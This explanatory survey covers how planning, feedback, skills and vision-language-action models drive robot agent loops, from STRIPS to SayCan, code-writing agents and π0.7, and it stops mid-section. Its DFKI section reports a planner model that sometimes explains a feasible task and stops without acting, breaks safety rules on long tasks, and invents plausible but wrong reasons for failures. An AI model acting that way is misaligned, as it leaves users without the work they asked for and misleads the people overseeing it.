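# Agent loops in robots: how planning, reflection, tool use and task decomposition work and fail in the physical world

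## What an agent loop in a robot is

An agent loop is a cycle in which a model observes, decides on a step, has a robot carry it out, checks the outcome and decides again. Robots have run on such cycles since around 1970, using planning programs that engineers wrote by hand. In recent systems, a large model often makes the decisions. It learned mainly from text and images, and is the same sort of model that answers questions and writes software. The robot's controllers still move the motors.

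*Agentic Robotics* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot putting a cup in a closed cabinet to separate three levels of work. Task planning selects the steps and puts them in order, such as opening the cabinet first. Motion planning finds a path for the arm that hits neither the door nor the shelf. Control regulates the grip force so that the cup neither slips nor cracks. The levels depend on one another. The plan "open the door, then place the cup" fails if the arm cannot reach the handle, and a grasp that lifts the cup may leave the fingers where they would hit the shelf. Methods that settle the steps and the geometry together are called task and motion planning.

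Grid Robotics' position paper *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) divides one turn of the loop into six steps: interpret the request, decide, invoke a capability, execute, verify, and then continue, recover, ask or report. In the cup example, the model determines that the robot must open the door first and sends a tool call (a structured request) to a door-opening skill. When the skill finishes running, the model checks a new image to see whether the door is open, and requests the grasp only if it is.

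### Acting on an estimate

The robot never sees the whole scene. While the door is shut it cannot tell whether the shelf has room, and its own hand may hide the cup at the moment of grasping. This is partial observability, and the standard mathematical treatment in AI comes from Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. They split the machine's job in two. A state estimator maintains a belief, meaning a probability for each state the world might be in, and a policy chooses actions from that belief. After an action $a$ and a sensor reading $o$, the estimator computes a new belief $b'$ from the old one $b$:

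$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a)\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\,b(s)$$

Here $T$ is the chance that the action turns state $s$ into state $s'$, and $O$ is the chance of getting that reading if $s'$ is the true state. Rescaling makes the probabilities add up to one.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose the grasping skill works 80% of the time and a wrist camera check is right 90% of the time. After a positive check, the belief that the hand holds the cup rises from 80% to about 97%. After a negative check, it falls to about 31%, which is still high enough that a second look from another side may be sensible. Kaelbling and colleagues do not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because most do both. For example, opening the cabinet clears the way for the cup and also reveals the shelf.

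Exact beliefs about a real kitchen usually take too much computation. As Hu and colleagues describe, working systems keep something that takes less, such as a map, a graph of objects and their relations, or a buffer of past observations, and these need not contain probabilities. In *TAMPAgent* (Mishra, Degirmenci and colleagues, 2026), the model can hold a belief as a sentence ("the mug is probably in the upper cabinet") until the sensors supply an outline of the object in an image, and then a position with measured depth. The picking action accepts only the measured position, so the robot has to sense where the object is before reaching for it.

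Estimates also go out of date, often because of the robot's own actions. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that moves an object, interprets its next instruction using the original map, and searches under a table for the object it just moved. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) notes that people also move things, paths become blocked and grasps slip. A plan can fail even when every action in it succeeds. In the kitchen task of *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026), mugs belong in a container that starts out closed, and a later view may reveal objects that the remaining plan doesn't cover. The robot's memory in that task stores the region where it last observed each object, and the time. The robot must infer that a cup is still there, and that inference becomes less reliable over time if anyone else is in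 the kitchen.

A mistaken check can also corrupt the estimate. Hu and colleagues cite Thea, a system that keeps lasting records of objects. Its developers reported that it had judged some failed actions successful. An error like that can leave "the hand holds the cup" in memory while the cup sits on the counter.

### Skills, and when control returns to the planner

A skill is a reusable behaviour that lasts for many control steps, such as grasping a cup or opening a drawer. The usual formal definition is the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced for machines that learn by trial and reward. An option has three parts, written $\langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta \rangle$:

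- $\mathcal{I}$, the initiation set, contains the states in which the skill may start. For their example of opening a door, a door must be present.
- $\pi$, the policy, chooses the movements: reach for the knob, grasp it, turn it.
- $\beta$, the termination condition, gives the probability that the skill ends in each state. For the door, it recognises that the door has opened.

A real robot cannot observe its true state directly, so the system has to test a skill's start condition against an estimate of that state. If the estimate wrongly puts the cup within reach, the grasping skill will start.

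While a skill runs, the planner normally leaves the movements to it. Hu and colleagues write the time of the planner's next decision, $\tau_{k+1}$, as the earliest moment after the last decision $\tau_k$ at which any of three conditions holds:

$$\tau_{k+1} = \min\{\,t > \tau_k : \beta = 1 \ \text{ or } \ e_t \in \mathcal{E} \ \text{ or } \ t - \tau_k \ge \Delta\,\}$$

The skill may end by its own rule ($\beta = 1$). An outside event $e_t$ from a list $\mathcal{E}$ may interrupt it, for instance when a sensor detects the cup slipping or the owner calls out that it was the other cup. Or a time limit $\Delta$ may run out before the skill has finished, in which case the planner decides again and may well choose the same skill. (Sutton and colleagues also let a skill time out, but their time limit is part of the skill's termination condition, whereas $\Delta$ belongs to the planner.) Sutton and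 colleagues showed that, even without an emergency, interrupting an option when a better one becomes available can beat following the original plan to the end of each option.

Designs differ a good deal in which of these they use. According to Hu and colleagues, Hi Robot reconsiders about once a second and whenever a user interjects, while Hi-VLA reconsiders every eight seconds by default. *ADM-Planner* (2026) has no regular interval, and its language model plans only if no plan exists, execution has failed, or new information affects the remaining steps. One grasp may take several action chunks, the short runs of motor commands that many robot policies produce in one go, and the end of a chunk is not a decision point for the planner.

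None of the three events proves that the step worked. A rule that stops the grasp once the fingers have closed will also stop it when they have closed on air, and a timer shows only that time has passed. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* therefore has the verifier, the component that judges outcomes, check separately whether the robot accepted the request, whether execution ended, whether the physical effect holds, and whether the result satisfies the person who asked. In the paper's example, a grasping skill reports success although the wrist camera shows the cup still on its shelf. The model attributes the miss to a grasp point hidden by the handle, so it has the robot view the cup from another side and try a different grasp rather than repeat the same call, which would probably have missed again.

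### What the models take in and put out

Four kinds of model appear in these loops, and inputs and outputs are the easiest way to tell them apart.

| Model | Takes in | Puts out | In the cup task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Text: the instruction, descriptions of the available skills | Text: sub-goals, plans, programs, tool calls | Puts "open cabinet" before "grasp cup" |
| Vision-language model | Images or video, with text | Descriptions, locations in the image, plans | Finds the cup and the door handle in the picture |
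| Vision-language-action model (VLA) | Images, the robot's joint positions, an instruction | Motor commands, often as an action chunk | Moves the hand to the handle and pulls |
| World action model (WAM) | Observations so far, an instruction | Predicted future observations, together with actions | Predicts the door swinging open and the motion that opens it |

To carry out a language model's plan, a robot needs another component to connect "the cup" to a position in space and produce the motion. A VLA does both, but only for bodies and actions that its training data or later adaptation have prepared it for. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) distinguishes VLAs from WAMs by what supervises them. A VLA starts from a vision-language model and learns from recorded robot actions alone, whereas a WAM starts from a video model and learns to predict both what the cameras will see and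 what the robot should do. Predicting what the cameras will see may matter only in training. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions Fast-WAM, which learns from video in this way but skips predicting the future when it runs.

The boundaries between roles are loose. GPT-6 Astra is a general model that OpenAI did not train specifically to control robots. Yet Hu and colleagues describe an early evaluation in which it directly supplied target positions for a robot's hand, and a conventional motion program moved the hand to them. A vision-language model can also serve as planner in one call and verifier in the next.

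### Where the loop came from

Around 1970, the Stanford Research Institute had a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms. Two programs, STRIPS and PLANEX, ran it (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972). STRIPS did the planning and represented each action by its preconditions, along with the statements the action would make true and those it would delete. Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, stated that software cannot fully model the outside world, so the robot must monitor whether its plan is succeeding.

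*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes PLANEX1, the first version of the monitoring program. For every point in a plan, PLANEX1 worked out the minimal set of facts that had to hold for the rest of the plan to succeed. Before each step it tested these sets, working backwards from the end of the plan, and resumed at the latest point whose facts held. If none held, it called STRIPS again. The robot could therefore skip steps that had become unnecessary and repeat steps that had failed. Fikes traces an anticipated scenario, without claiming that the robot had run it. The robot must bring three boxes together, but its model misplaces one box, omits another and wrongly lists a door as open. The robot bumps into the unknown box, adds it to the model and tries again. It then discovers that the misplaced box is already where it should be, drops that push from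 the plan, finds the door shut, and plans a route through two other doors. PLANEX1 already had most of the modern loop, but it checked its progress by proving statements from the stored model, so it would accept a false fact that no sensor had corrected.

The next problem was slow planning. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, recalls that the robots of the early 1980s sensed, planned and acted in strict sequence, so the world could change while the planner worked, and after one unexpected outcome the robot could carry out its remaining steps in the wrong situation. Researchers ended up chasing the robot to press its emergency stop. Several groups independently decided to run three layers at the same time: a controller with fast feedback loops and almost no memory, a sequencer that picks the next behaviour based on what has happened so far, and a deliberator that reasons slowly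 about the future. Gat wanted controllers that reliably detect their own failures, since no controller on a real robot can avoid failing altogether.

The version called 3T already had something close to the three return events. Bonasso, Firby and colleagues report in *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*, a 1990s paper, that their sequencer ended or replaced a skill when a monitored condition occurred, a timeout expired, or the planner changed the plan. Their trash-collecting robot, Chip, did not use the planning layer, and it picked up hundreds of items over many trials and ran for several hours. Much useful robot work turned out to be routine sequencing. In 2022, SayCan and Inner Monologue used a language model to choose the next skill.

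### What sets a robot apart from a software agent

Software agents run the same kind of loop well enough to finish long programming tasks, but they rely partly on being able to undo mistakes. A programming agent can usually restore a file it has damaged, while a robot in a kitchen can't restore a cup it has dropped and broken. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that physical actions may have delayed, uncertain or irreversible consequences. Errors compound over long tasks because even a miss that breaks nothing can knock the cup on its side and make the second attempt harder.

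Unlike a program under repair, which normally stays as it is while the model runs, a kitchen keeps changing. A cup may keep sliding, for example, and any delay between an observation and the action based on it makes the observation less accurate. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* therefore puts a fast event monitor beside the planning model. The monitor can slow or stop the robot before the model has reacted.

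A robot also has to know whether the task is done. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, observe that software usually comes with tests, which an agent can easily run after every edit. Physical tasks come with no such tests, so the robot has to infer success from its sensors. Li and colleagues cite FailBench, a benchmark on which the best of thirteen vision-language detectors judged manipulation outcomes with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of only 0.77. If that detector erred equally often in both directions, and the grasp again worked four times in five, the cup would actually be in the hand after 54% of "failed" verdicts, and a robot that let go to try again would release it. The benchmark *RobotWorld* (2026) found a similar gap in simulation. Agents could build perception and control routines and revise them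 from feedback, but finishing a task also required them to preserve what they had already achieved, meet time limits and recognise when they had reached the goal.

Researchers disagree about which part of the system should do the planning and checking. Some want a general model to do both and to run the robot through skills and code. Others want trained robot policies to do the planning, either inside the control system or just above it. A third group would let either kind of model propose what the robot does, as long as something outside the model checks every plan before the robot moves.

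## The case for letting a general model run the robot through skills and code

Researchers who want a general model to run the robot point out that such a model can already work out that a spill calls for a sponge, find a door handle in a photograph, and write a program, then fix it after reading the error message. It learned all this without robot data, which is scarce. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (Tsui, Fang and Hwu, 2026) puts robot datasets at four to five orders of magnitude smaller than the text collections that language models learn from. On this view, the robot mostly needs good tools, such as a camera query, a map, a motion planner and a few dependable skills, which the model can call much as a programming agent calls a compiler.

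Tsui and colleagues also argue that robotics groups waste effort by building their own agent programs, each tied to one platform, when software companies already maintain programs that handle the basic loop, long sessions and retries after errors. To test the idea, they connected Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for software agents, to three robot simulators without changing its loop. It solved 85% to 96% of the tasks, but under generous conditions. The agent received exact object positions instead of camera images. It also had a built-in check that reported success and could start a task over after a failed script, neither of which would be available in a real kitchen. It averaged 2 to 26 attempts per task, depending on difficulty.

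The robot should also improve whenever the model does, with no new demonstrations to collect. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that the following week an OpenAI employee had Astra paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, and that the results were astonishingly good after five attempts. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model might eventually handle both the reasoning and the movements. In most of the systems below, the model only decides what to do and with which object, and other software moves the arm.

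### Choosing skills by score

The approach is older than ChatGPT. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, April 2022) described SayCan, a Google system for a wheeled robot with one arm. The team wanted to use a language model's everyday knowledge without its impractical suggestions. For example, a model asked how a robot would bring an apple might suggest buying one at a shop.

SayCan therefore never lets the model answer freely. It takes a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "find an apple", and computes how probable the language model makes each description as the next line of the plan. A second number estimates whether the skill would work from where the robot is now. This estimate comes from reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so it behaves roughly like a probability of success. The robot carries out the skill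 with the highest product:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i)\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)$$

Here $i$ is the instruction, $\ell_\pi$ the description of skill $\pi$, $s$ the current state and $c_\pi$ the event that the skill succeeds. Multiplying the two makes sense if a skill that fails contributes nothing to the task.

Suppose someone asks for an apple and no apple is in view. With invented numbers, the scores might look like this:

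| Skill | Language score | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the apple | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find an apple | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |

On its own, the language model would have the robot reach for an apple that isn't in view. Multiplying the language model's score by the estimated chance of success selects "find an apple" instead. SayCan adds that line to the plan, runs the skill and scores the whole list again. With the apple now in view, the estimated chance of picking it up is much higher, so "pick up the apple" scores highest. The cycle continues until "done" has the highest score. SayCan needs both scores because the language model never receives an image and the success estimate doesn't consider the user's request.

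Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. It chose a correct plan for 84% of them and completed 74%. When the researchers removed the success estimate and relied on the language score alone, correct plans fell to 67%. A language model without a camera has little information about the current situation, and the steepest drop, from 64% to 18%, came on eleven instructions that depended heavily on it, for instance because the robot had already done part of the job.

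The same experiments gave early support to the claim that better models make better robots. Replacing an older language model, FLAN, with the larger PaLM raised correct plans from 70% to 84% and completed tasks from 61% to 74%. The researchers described this as halving the errors, which is about right for planning, but failures to complete the task fell by only a third. Correct plans can still fail during execution. When the researchers added drawer skills, SayCan planned all 21 drawer requests correctly, but the robot completed only 33% of them because the chained drawer movements kept failing, which a better planner would not have fixed.

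### Adding feedback, then code

SayCan had no reliable way to detect that a skill had failed. Once the robot had tried to pick up the apple, the plan listed "pick up the apple" as a finished step. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added a line of text after each skill so that the language model could take the outcome into account. The text might report whether the skill had succeeded, list the objects in view, or give a person's answer to a question the model had asked.

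In some of 120 trials in SayCan's kitchen setting, people deliberately made skills fail. The completion rate was 30.8% for SayCan alone, 48.7% with success reports, and 60.4% with both success reports and a list of visible objects. A person supplied the object list, so the last figure shows how much accurate feedback helped, but not whether the robot could produce it. False reports of failure led to needless retries, and false reports of success misled the planner. Sometimes the model ignored the feedback and proposed handling objects that were not there.

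Both systems still chose from a fixed list. If the list has no skill for moving a can slightly to the right, the robot can't do it. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, had the model write a Python program instead. Its prompt contains a few instructions paired with code, along with the names of functions that locate objects and move the robot. For the request "move the cup left until it no longer blocks the cabinet door", a program of this kind might read:

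```
while blocks("cup", "cabinet door"):
    x, y = get_position("cup")
    move_to("cup", x - 0.05, y)
```

On each pass the program looks up the cup's position again and moves the cup five centimetres. This feedback loop runs without another call to the model. If the function `blocks` doesn't exist yet, the system detects the missing name and has the model write the function, then does the same for any missing function inside it. On 37 robot-programming problems, writing missing functions this way raised the best model's pass rate from 81% to 95%.

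Liang and colleagues also compared their method with CLIPort, a policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations, on simulated tasks with coloured blocks and bowls. CLIPort did better on familiar tasks that required precise spatial arrangement, with a success rate of 97% against 89%. With unfamiliar instructions and objects, its success rate fell to about zero, while the generated programs still completed 80% of the multi-step tasks and 62% of the spatial ones. Supporters of general models would predict this pattern, although blocks on a table are easy to handle. The generated programs could do only what the available functions allowed, they did poorly on requests much more complex than the examples in the prompt, and nobody could tell beforehand whether a given program would work.

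### A complete loop: the DFKI system

By 2026 general models had long been able to call tools, and a robotics group could assemble the whole loop from commercial parts. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop built this way at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Their main robot, Mobipick, has a wheeled base and one arm with a camera near the gripper. It worked among three tables that held a screwdriver, a power drill, a multimeter, a relay and a blue box.

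A user speaks to the robot and speech recognition turns the request into text. A small model, the router, then separates conversation from instructions. Questions and small talk go to a chatbot. Instructions go to the planner and executor, which runs on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. It has four main tools:

- `act` carries out exactly one action: navigate, move the arm, perceive, pick, place, insert, listen or speak.
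- `reflect` records a short written plan or assessment and changes nothing in the room.
- The state snapshot returns facts such as "the multimeter is on table 1", which separate software derives from recent sensor readings.
- The event check returns anything that has come in since the last check, such as an emergency stop or a change of mind from the user.

In one trial, the robot was told to put the multimeter in the box and take it to table 2. The prompt directs the model to write a brief plan, request a snapshot, take one action, check for events and repeat. In most runs, the robot searched for the multimeter, picked it up, found the box, put the multimeter in and carried the box to table 2. Each `pick` relies on a good deal of conventional robotics, including finding the object's exact position and orientation, choosing a grasp and planning the arm's path. The skill then returns a short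 text, which may be "success" or a reason for failure, such as an unreachable pose. The model chooses its next action based on this text and perhaps a new snapshot, without any replanning rule written by the programmers.

The most impressive trial required planning ahead. The robot had to move a box with a multimeter inside from table 3 to table 2. Its instructions forbade placing anything on a surface it had not inspected, and it could not inspect a table while holding the full box, because pointing the camera down would have tipped the multimeter out. The robot went to table 2 and inspected it before collecting the box. Fetching the box first, the more obvious plan, would have left it unable to check for a free spot. The engineers had described the constraints in the prompt, but the model had to work out the order of the steps from them.

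The group adapted the system to a second robot, Valdemar, in about a day. Valdemar is an agricultural robot that drives between points in a garden and scans plants. The group rewrote the parts of the prompt that describe the robot, its surroundings and its available actions, then connected the same tools to Valdemar's software. When Valdemar's battery ran low during a mission, the model interrupted the scanning, sent the robot to recharge and then resumed where it had left off. This is good evidence that the approach is flexible, although Valdemar already had working skills for driving, docking and scanning, and the group tested the transfer only in simulation.

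### Where the DFKI loop broke down

Sometimes the model explained how to do a feasible task and then stopped without moving the robot. Lima and colleagues added another model, the goal completion critic, to catch this. The critic reads the user's goal and the log of plans, actions and results, and decides whether the robot made a real physical attempt. If the log contains little besides explanation, the critic can prompt the planner to continue. It is supposed to let the robot stop when the task is impossible, when repeated failures block it, or when going on would require the user's consent.

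The critic has no tools of its own, so it cannot look at the table. It can tell from the log if the robot never tried the task, but if the log records a successful placement and the cup has since fallen over, the critic has no evidence of the fall.

The researchers also warn that when a skill fails without returning a reason, the model may invent one that is plausible but wrong. For example, a model that attributes a failed grasp to a heavy object may look for a lighter one when the actual problem was the angle of the arm. To address this, they extracted short diagnostic messages from the robot's software logs and gave them to the model.

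In other cases the model had the right information but did not use it. Asked for a tool to drive a screw, it chose the screwdriver over the power drill because the screwdriver was lighter, although the prompt stated that the screwdriver was harder to grasp. The planned motion would have driven the arm into the table, and the user pressed the emergency stop. The model handled the stop fairly well, learning of it through an event check, waiting for the release, and switching to the drill when the user asked for it. In a long tidying task, the robot set the box down on table 2 without inspecting the surface again, which caused no problem because there was still plenty of room. When someone asked Valdemar for a somersault, the model correctly refused but then offered driving patterns that Valdemar could not perform either.

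The group tried to fix such behaviour through the prompt, with mixed results. Despite repeated rewording, the model checked for events irregularly, sometimes several times in quick succession. To get the robot to follow a safety rule, the researchers often had to repeat it in several parts of the prompt, and the robot still broke rules occasionally on long tasks. Tsui and colleagues had a related problem in simulation, where tips that had helped on one set of tasks lowered success on another from 85.7% to 81.4%.

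How much these faults count against the general view depends on which of them a better model would remove. The DFKI trials were proofs of concept without success rates, and o3 is well behind the models of late 2026. A stronger model might well follow the prompt more faithfully and talk less. But some faults lie elsewhere in the system. The DFKI loop checks for events only between actions, so if the battery runs low just after Valdemar starts a long drive away from its shelter, the robot finishes the drive before it turns back. A better model wouldn't change that, because the model isn't running while the robot drives.

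### A humanoid without a VLA

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a project at Stanford and Caltech, goes further by removing a component that many groups regard as essential. It describes the common design for humanoid robots as three layers, in which a vision-language model interprets the scene and the instruction, a VLA turns that interpretation into commands, and a fast controller coordinates the body. Huh, Gu and colleagues asked whether the VLA was still necessary, and built a system in which GPT-6 Astra directly calls the skills of a Unitree G1 humanoid.

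The skills are navigating, picking, placing, opening a drawer and picking something out of a drawer. They share one format for targets and results, so Astra can combine them as the task requires. To open a drawer, for example, the robot lines itself up with the handle by sight, hooks it and walks backwards. The skills correct small errors by retrying, without involving Astra.

A humanoid's cameras show only what is in front of it, so HomeBody builds a memory first. The researchers told the robot it was a kitchen robot and should explore. Astra chose where to go, while the robot recorded video, depth images, laser scans and its own joint positions. Astra then used the recordings to build a digital twin, a simulated copy of the kitchen, which lets the system reason about places out of sight.

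In one demonstration, a person said they had forgotten their medicine and asked the robot to get it and throw out a spoiled carton. The medicine was out of view, so HomeBody used stored images from the exploration to identify the correct drawer. It opened the drawer with its right hand, gave the person the medicine and threw away the carton with its left. In the other demonstration, it gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away spoiled milk and juice, which took repeated trips across the room. The kitchen was new to the system, and the researchers trained no additional policy for it.

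The view's supporters have requests like these in mind, which are vague, spread over a room, and dependent on ordinary knowledge about drawers and medicine. But two tasks in one kitchen cannot establish how reliable the system is. Removing the VLA also moved much of the physical difficulty into the skills, and the library described here has no skill for wiping the counter or pouring the milk.

*EmbodiedBrain* (2026) combines Astra, a G1 and a lasting spatial memory, and divides the work as HomeBody does. Astra chooses a destination and marks it on an overhead map, a conventional, well-understood path planner finds a route that avoids collisions, and a controller follows it. In a real-world test, the G1 found a bed, walked to a fruit-and-vegetable area and returned to the same bed after the researchers had switched off some of the lights.

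### How much the tools contribute

A function called `stack_objects_in_order` contains most of a stacking task. A model that calls it at the right moment will look capable, but much of the credit belongs to the engineer who wrote the function. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, set out to separate the two contributions. Their benchmark, CaP-Bench, has twelve models write programs for seven simulated tasks, among them lifting a cube, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg and passing an object between two arms. The functions and the feedback vary across eight settings:

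| Setting | Functions available | Feedback during the task |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level, with exact object positions | None; one program |
| S2 | High-level, with camera-based perception | None; one program |
| S3 | Low-level, with examples of use | None; one program |
| S4 | Low-level, definitions only | None; one program |
| M1 | High-level | Program output and error messages |
| M2 | High-level | As M1, plus camera images |
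| M3 | High-level | As M1, plus a written account of what changed in the scene |
| M4 | Low-level, with examples of use | As M3 |

When the models had only one program to write, average success rose steadily from S4 to S1 as the functions did more of the work. Programs built from low-level functions crashed more often, but crashes explain only part of the difference. In S4, no model matched the human reference programs, which succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. The comparison favors the humans because seven of the researchers wrote those programs and debugged them until they worked, while each model had a single attempt. The strongest models in the test date from late 2025, and newer ones may have closed some of the gap.

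Feedback made up for much of what the simpler functions lacked. Most models did better when they could read their program's output and error messages (M1). The successful ones wrote their own checks, such as printing the heights of two cubes to confirm that one was on top of the other. Adding raw camera images (M2) made results worse than text alone. Fu and colleagues suspect that general models have had little training in reasoning about code and pictures of physical work together. A separate vision-language model helped most. It described in words what had changed since the last attempt and whether the task was complete. With that description, Gemini 3 Pro using low-level functions (M4) did better than it had in a single attempt with high-level ones, and could do as well as it did with high-level functions and the same feedback.

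This gives the case for general models qualified support. A model does not need engineers to package every task in advance, provided that it can try, get the result in a form it can use, and try again. CaP-Agent0, a system built on this principle, uses the written scene descriptions, drafts several candidate programs at each turn and merges them, and keeps a library of nine helper functions distilled from programs that had worked. It matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. In another simulated test, a mobile robot had to find a radio and pick it up from a table. CaP-Agent0 succeeded in 56% of 25 trials and the human-written program in 36%, largely because CaP-Agent0 moved the robot to get a better view when the robot came too close and lost sight of the radio. CaP-Agent0 also ran on two real robots, where it searched under a row of cups for a hidden object.

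One of their experiments departs from the pure form of the view, in which a general model needs no robot experience. They further trained a small open model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, by rewarding programs that worked in simulation. On a real arm, its success rate at stacking cubes, measured over 25 trials, rose from 12% to 76%. The researchers attribute the transfer to the model still writing code that called the same perception and movement functions, which stay fixed between simulator and robot. The code interface was therefore useful, but the gain came from the added robot experience.

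The weak point of this approach is physical contact. Fu and colleagues describe program-based control as brittle when the robot must adjust continuously while touching something, as in inserting a peg or pouring. Tsui and colleagues never succeeded at peg insertion, even with exact positions and repeated attempts. Astra has a similar weakness when it directs the hand itself. Hu and colleagues report that it did best on simulated tasks that demanded understanding and worst on those that demanded precise or fast movement. It also pauses for seconds between movements, and Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that it reacts too poorly to sudden changes to take over robotics. Fu and colleagues suggest letting the coding agent manage the task's logic and error recovery, and giving the delicate movements back to a VLA.

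## The case for trained robot policies that plan inside or just above control

When a VLA handles the delicate movements, a general model still does the planning. Several companies that train robot policies want to move planning into the trained policy as well, or into a thin layer just above it that also learns from robot experience. In towel folding, for example, a tool call can name the towel and two of its corners, but it has no practical way to specify how hard to pinch, how fast to pull, or what to do in the half second after a corner starts to slip. A policy can learn those things from recordings of robots doing the job. The plan also depends on them, because whether the next step is "fold again" or "pick the corner up again" depends on how the last movement went. A planner that receives only "success" or "failure" lacks most of that information.

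A shirt-folding experiment shows how hard this knowledge is to write down. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Its folding data came mostly from small, light robots, whose human operators often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table before lifting it. The researchers then ran the model on a pair of larger, heavier arms for which they had no laundry data. The robot came straight down on the cloth instead, a grasp that suits those arms better, and folded the shirt in 80% of attempts. Ten expert operators, also trying the task on those arms for the first time, managed 80.6%. An engineer writing a folding function would probably have had to work out the new grasp by hand.

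Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the turning point to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a large model for text and images trained to output robot actions directly.

### How a VLA produces movement

A large model is too slow to compute every motor command separately, so a VLA produces commands in action chunks. *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (Sa, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines an action chunk as a fixed number of consecutive commands from a single run of the model. For two arms with seven joints and a gripper each, one command contains 16 numbers, so a chunk of 50 commands contains 800. Producing the commands together means the model runs less often, and the movement is smoother because each command fits the ones around it.

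π0.7 has about five billion parameters. Most of them belong to a vision-language model that processes the images and the prompt. A smaller network, the action expert, uses that model's internal activations to generate chunks of 50 commands. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second of movement. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to a new chunk based on newer images, which the model computes while the old chunk is still running.

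The action expert generates a chunk by flow matching, which turns random numbers into a plausible movement in a few steps. During training, the researchers take a recorded chunk $x_1$, mix it with random noise $x_0$, and train the network $v_\theta$ to output the direction from the noise to the recording:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(x_s, s) - (x_1 - x_0) \big\|^2, \qquad x_s = (1-s)\,x_0 + s\,x_1$$

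The number $s$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recording), and the network also receives the images, the joint positions and the instruction. At run time, the network starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction, in five steps for π0.7. The method suits robots because there are often several good ways to move. If half the demonstrations pass a cup on the left and half on the right, a model that learned the average would steer into the cup, while flow matching can produce either path.

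None of this ensures that the robot opens the cabinet before it picks up the cup, because an action chunk covers a second and the plan for a kitchen task covers minutes.

### Where the plan enters

π0.5, a VLA that Physical Intelligence announced in April 2025, writes its own plan one step at a time. Given "clean the kitchen" and the current images, the model first predicts the next subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and its action expert then generates the movements to carry it out (Xu, Li and Ye, 2026, *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models*).

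Hi Robot, from February 2025, puts the first stage in a separate vision-language model. This model sends short written subtasks to a VLA below it about once a second, or sooner if the user speaks. If someone says "leave that, it isn't rubbish", the upper model interprets the correction and sends the VLA a different subtask. *HiMe* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats Hi Robot as typical of designs whose planner sees only the current scene. Such a planner can respond to a correction but can't tell from one image whether the robot has already salted the soup.

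Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, also from 2025, keeps the reasoning inside the VLA, as Hu and colleagues note, and writes it out before acting. Xu and colleagues mention a similar method, Embodied Chain-of-Thought, which trains a VLA to reason about the plan, the current subtask, the movement and the relevant parts of the image.

A short subtask still leaves a lot open. "Open the fridge door" does not specify how to hold the handle. π0.7, released in April 2026, therefore accepts several kinds of steering besides the overall task:

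- Subtask text names the next step. It comes from a high-level model with the same architecture or from a person.
- Subgoal images show what each camera should see a few seconds from now, including where the gripper should be. A separate image-generation model produces them from the current view and the subtask.
- Metadata describes how to do the job. In training, it records how long each episode took, how good the result was on a scale of 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake. When the robot is running, the researchers always request quality 5, no mistakes and a speed near the fast end of the recordings.

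The system requests new subgoal images whenever the subtask changes, and otherwise every four seconds. The robot keeps moving while they are in preparation.

These inputs also let people teach π0.7 a task by talking. Ai and colleagues wanted it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which they had collected no robot data. Asking for a cooked sweet potato would not have worked, so a person talked the robot through the job with instructions like "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The researchers then trained the high-level model on those coaching sessions. Across five new tasks, the robot did roughly as well on its own as it had with a live coach, without any new recordings of arm movements.

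This is probably the best evidence for a thin planning layer, but it also supports the opposing case. The movements were already in the policy, so the new tasks required only the right words in the right order, which a general model might also have supplied. The policy's own abilities still limit performance. Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90% on tasks the model has trained on, and 60% to 80% on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a new robot.

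### Remembering a fifteen-minute task

A robot washing dishes needs to know whether it has already used soap, and the current image may not show it. Feeding every past image to the model would make it far too slow. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *MEM*, split the memory in two, which lets Physical Intelligence's models keep track of tasks lasting up to about fifteen minutes:

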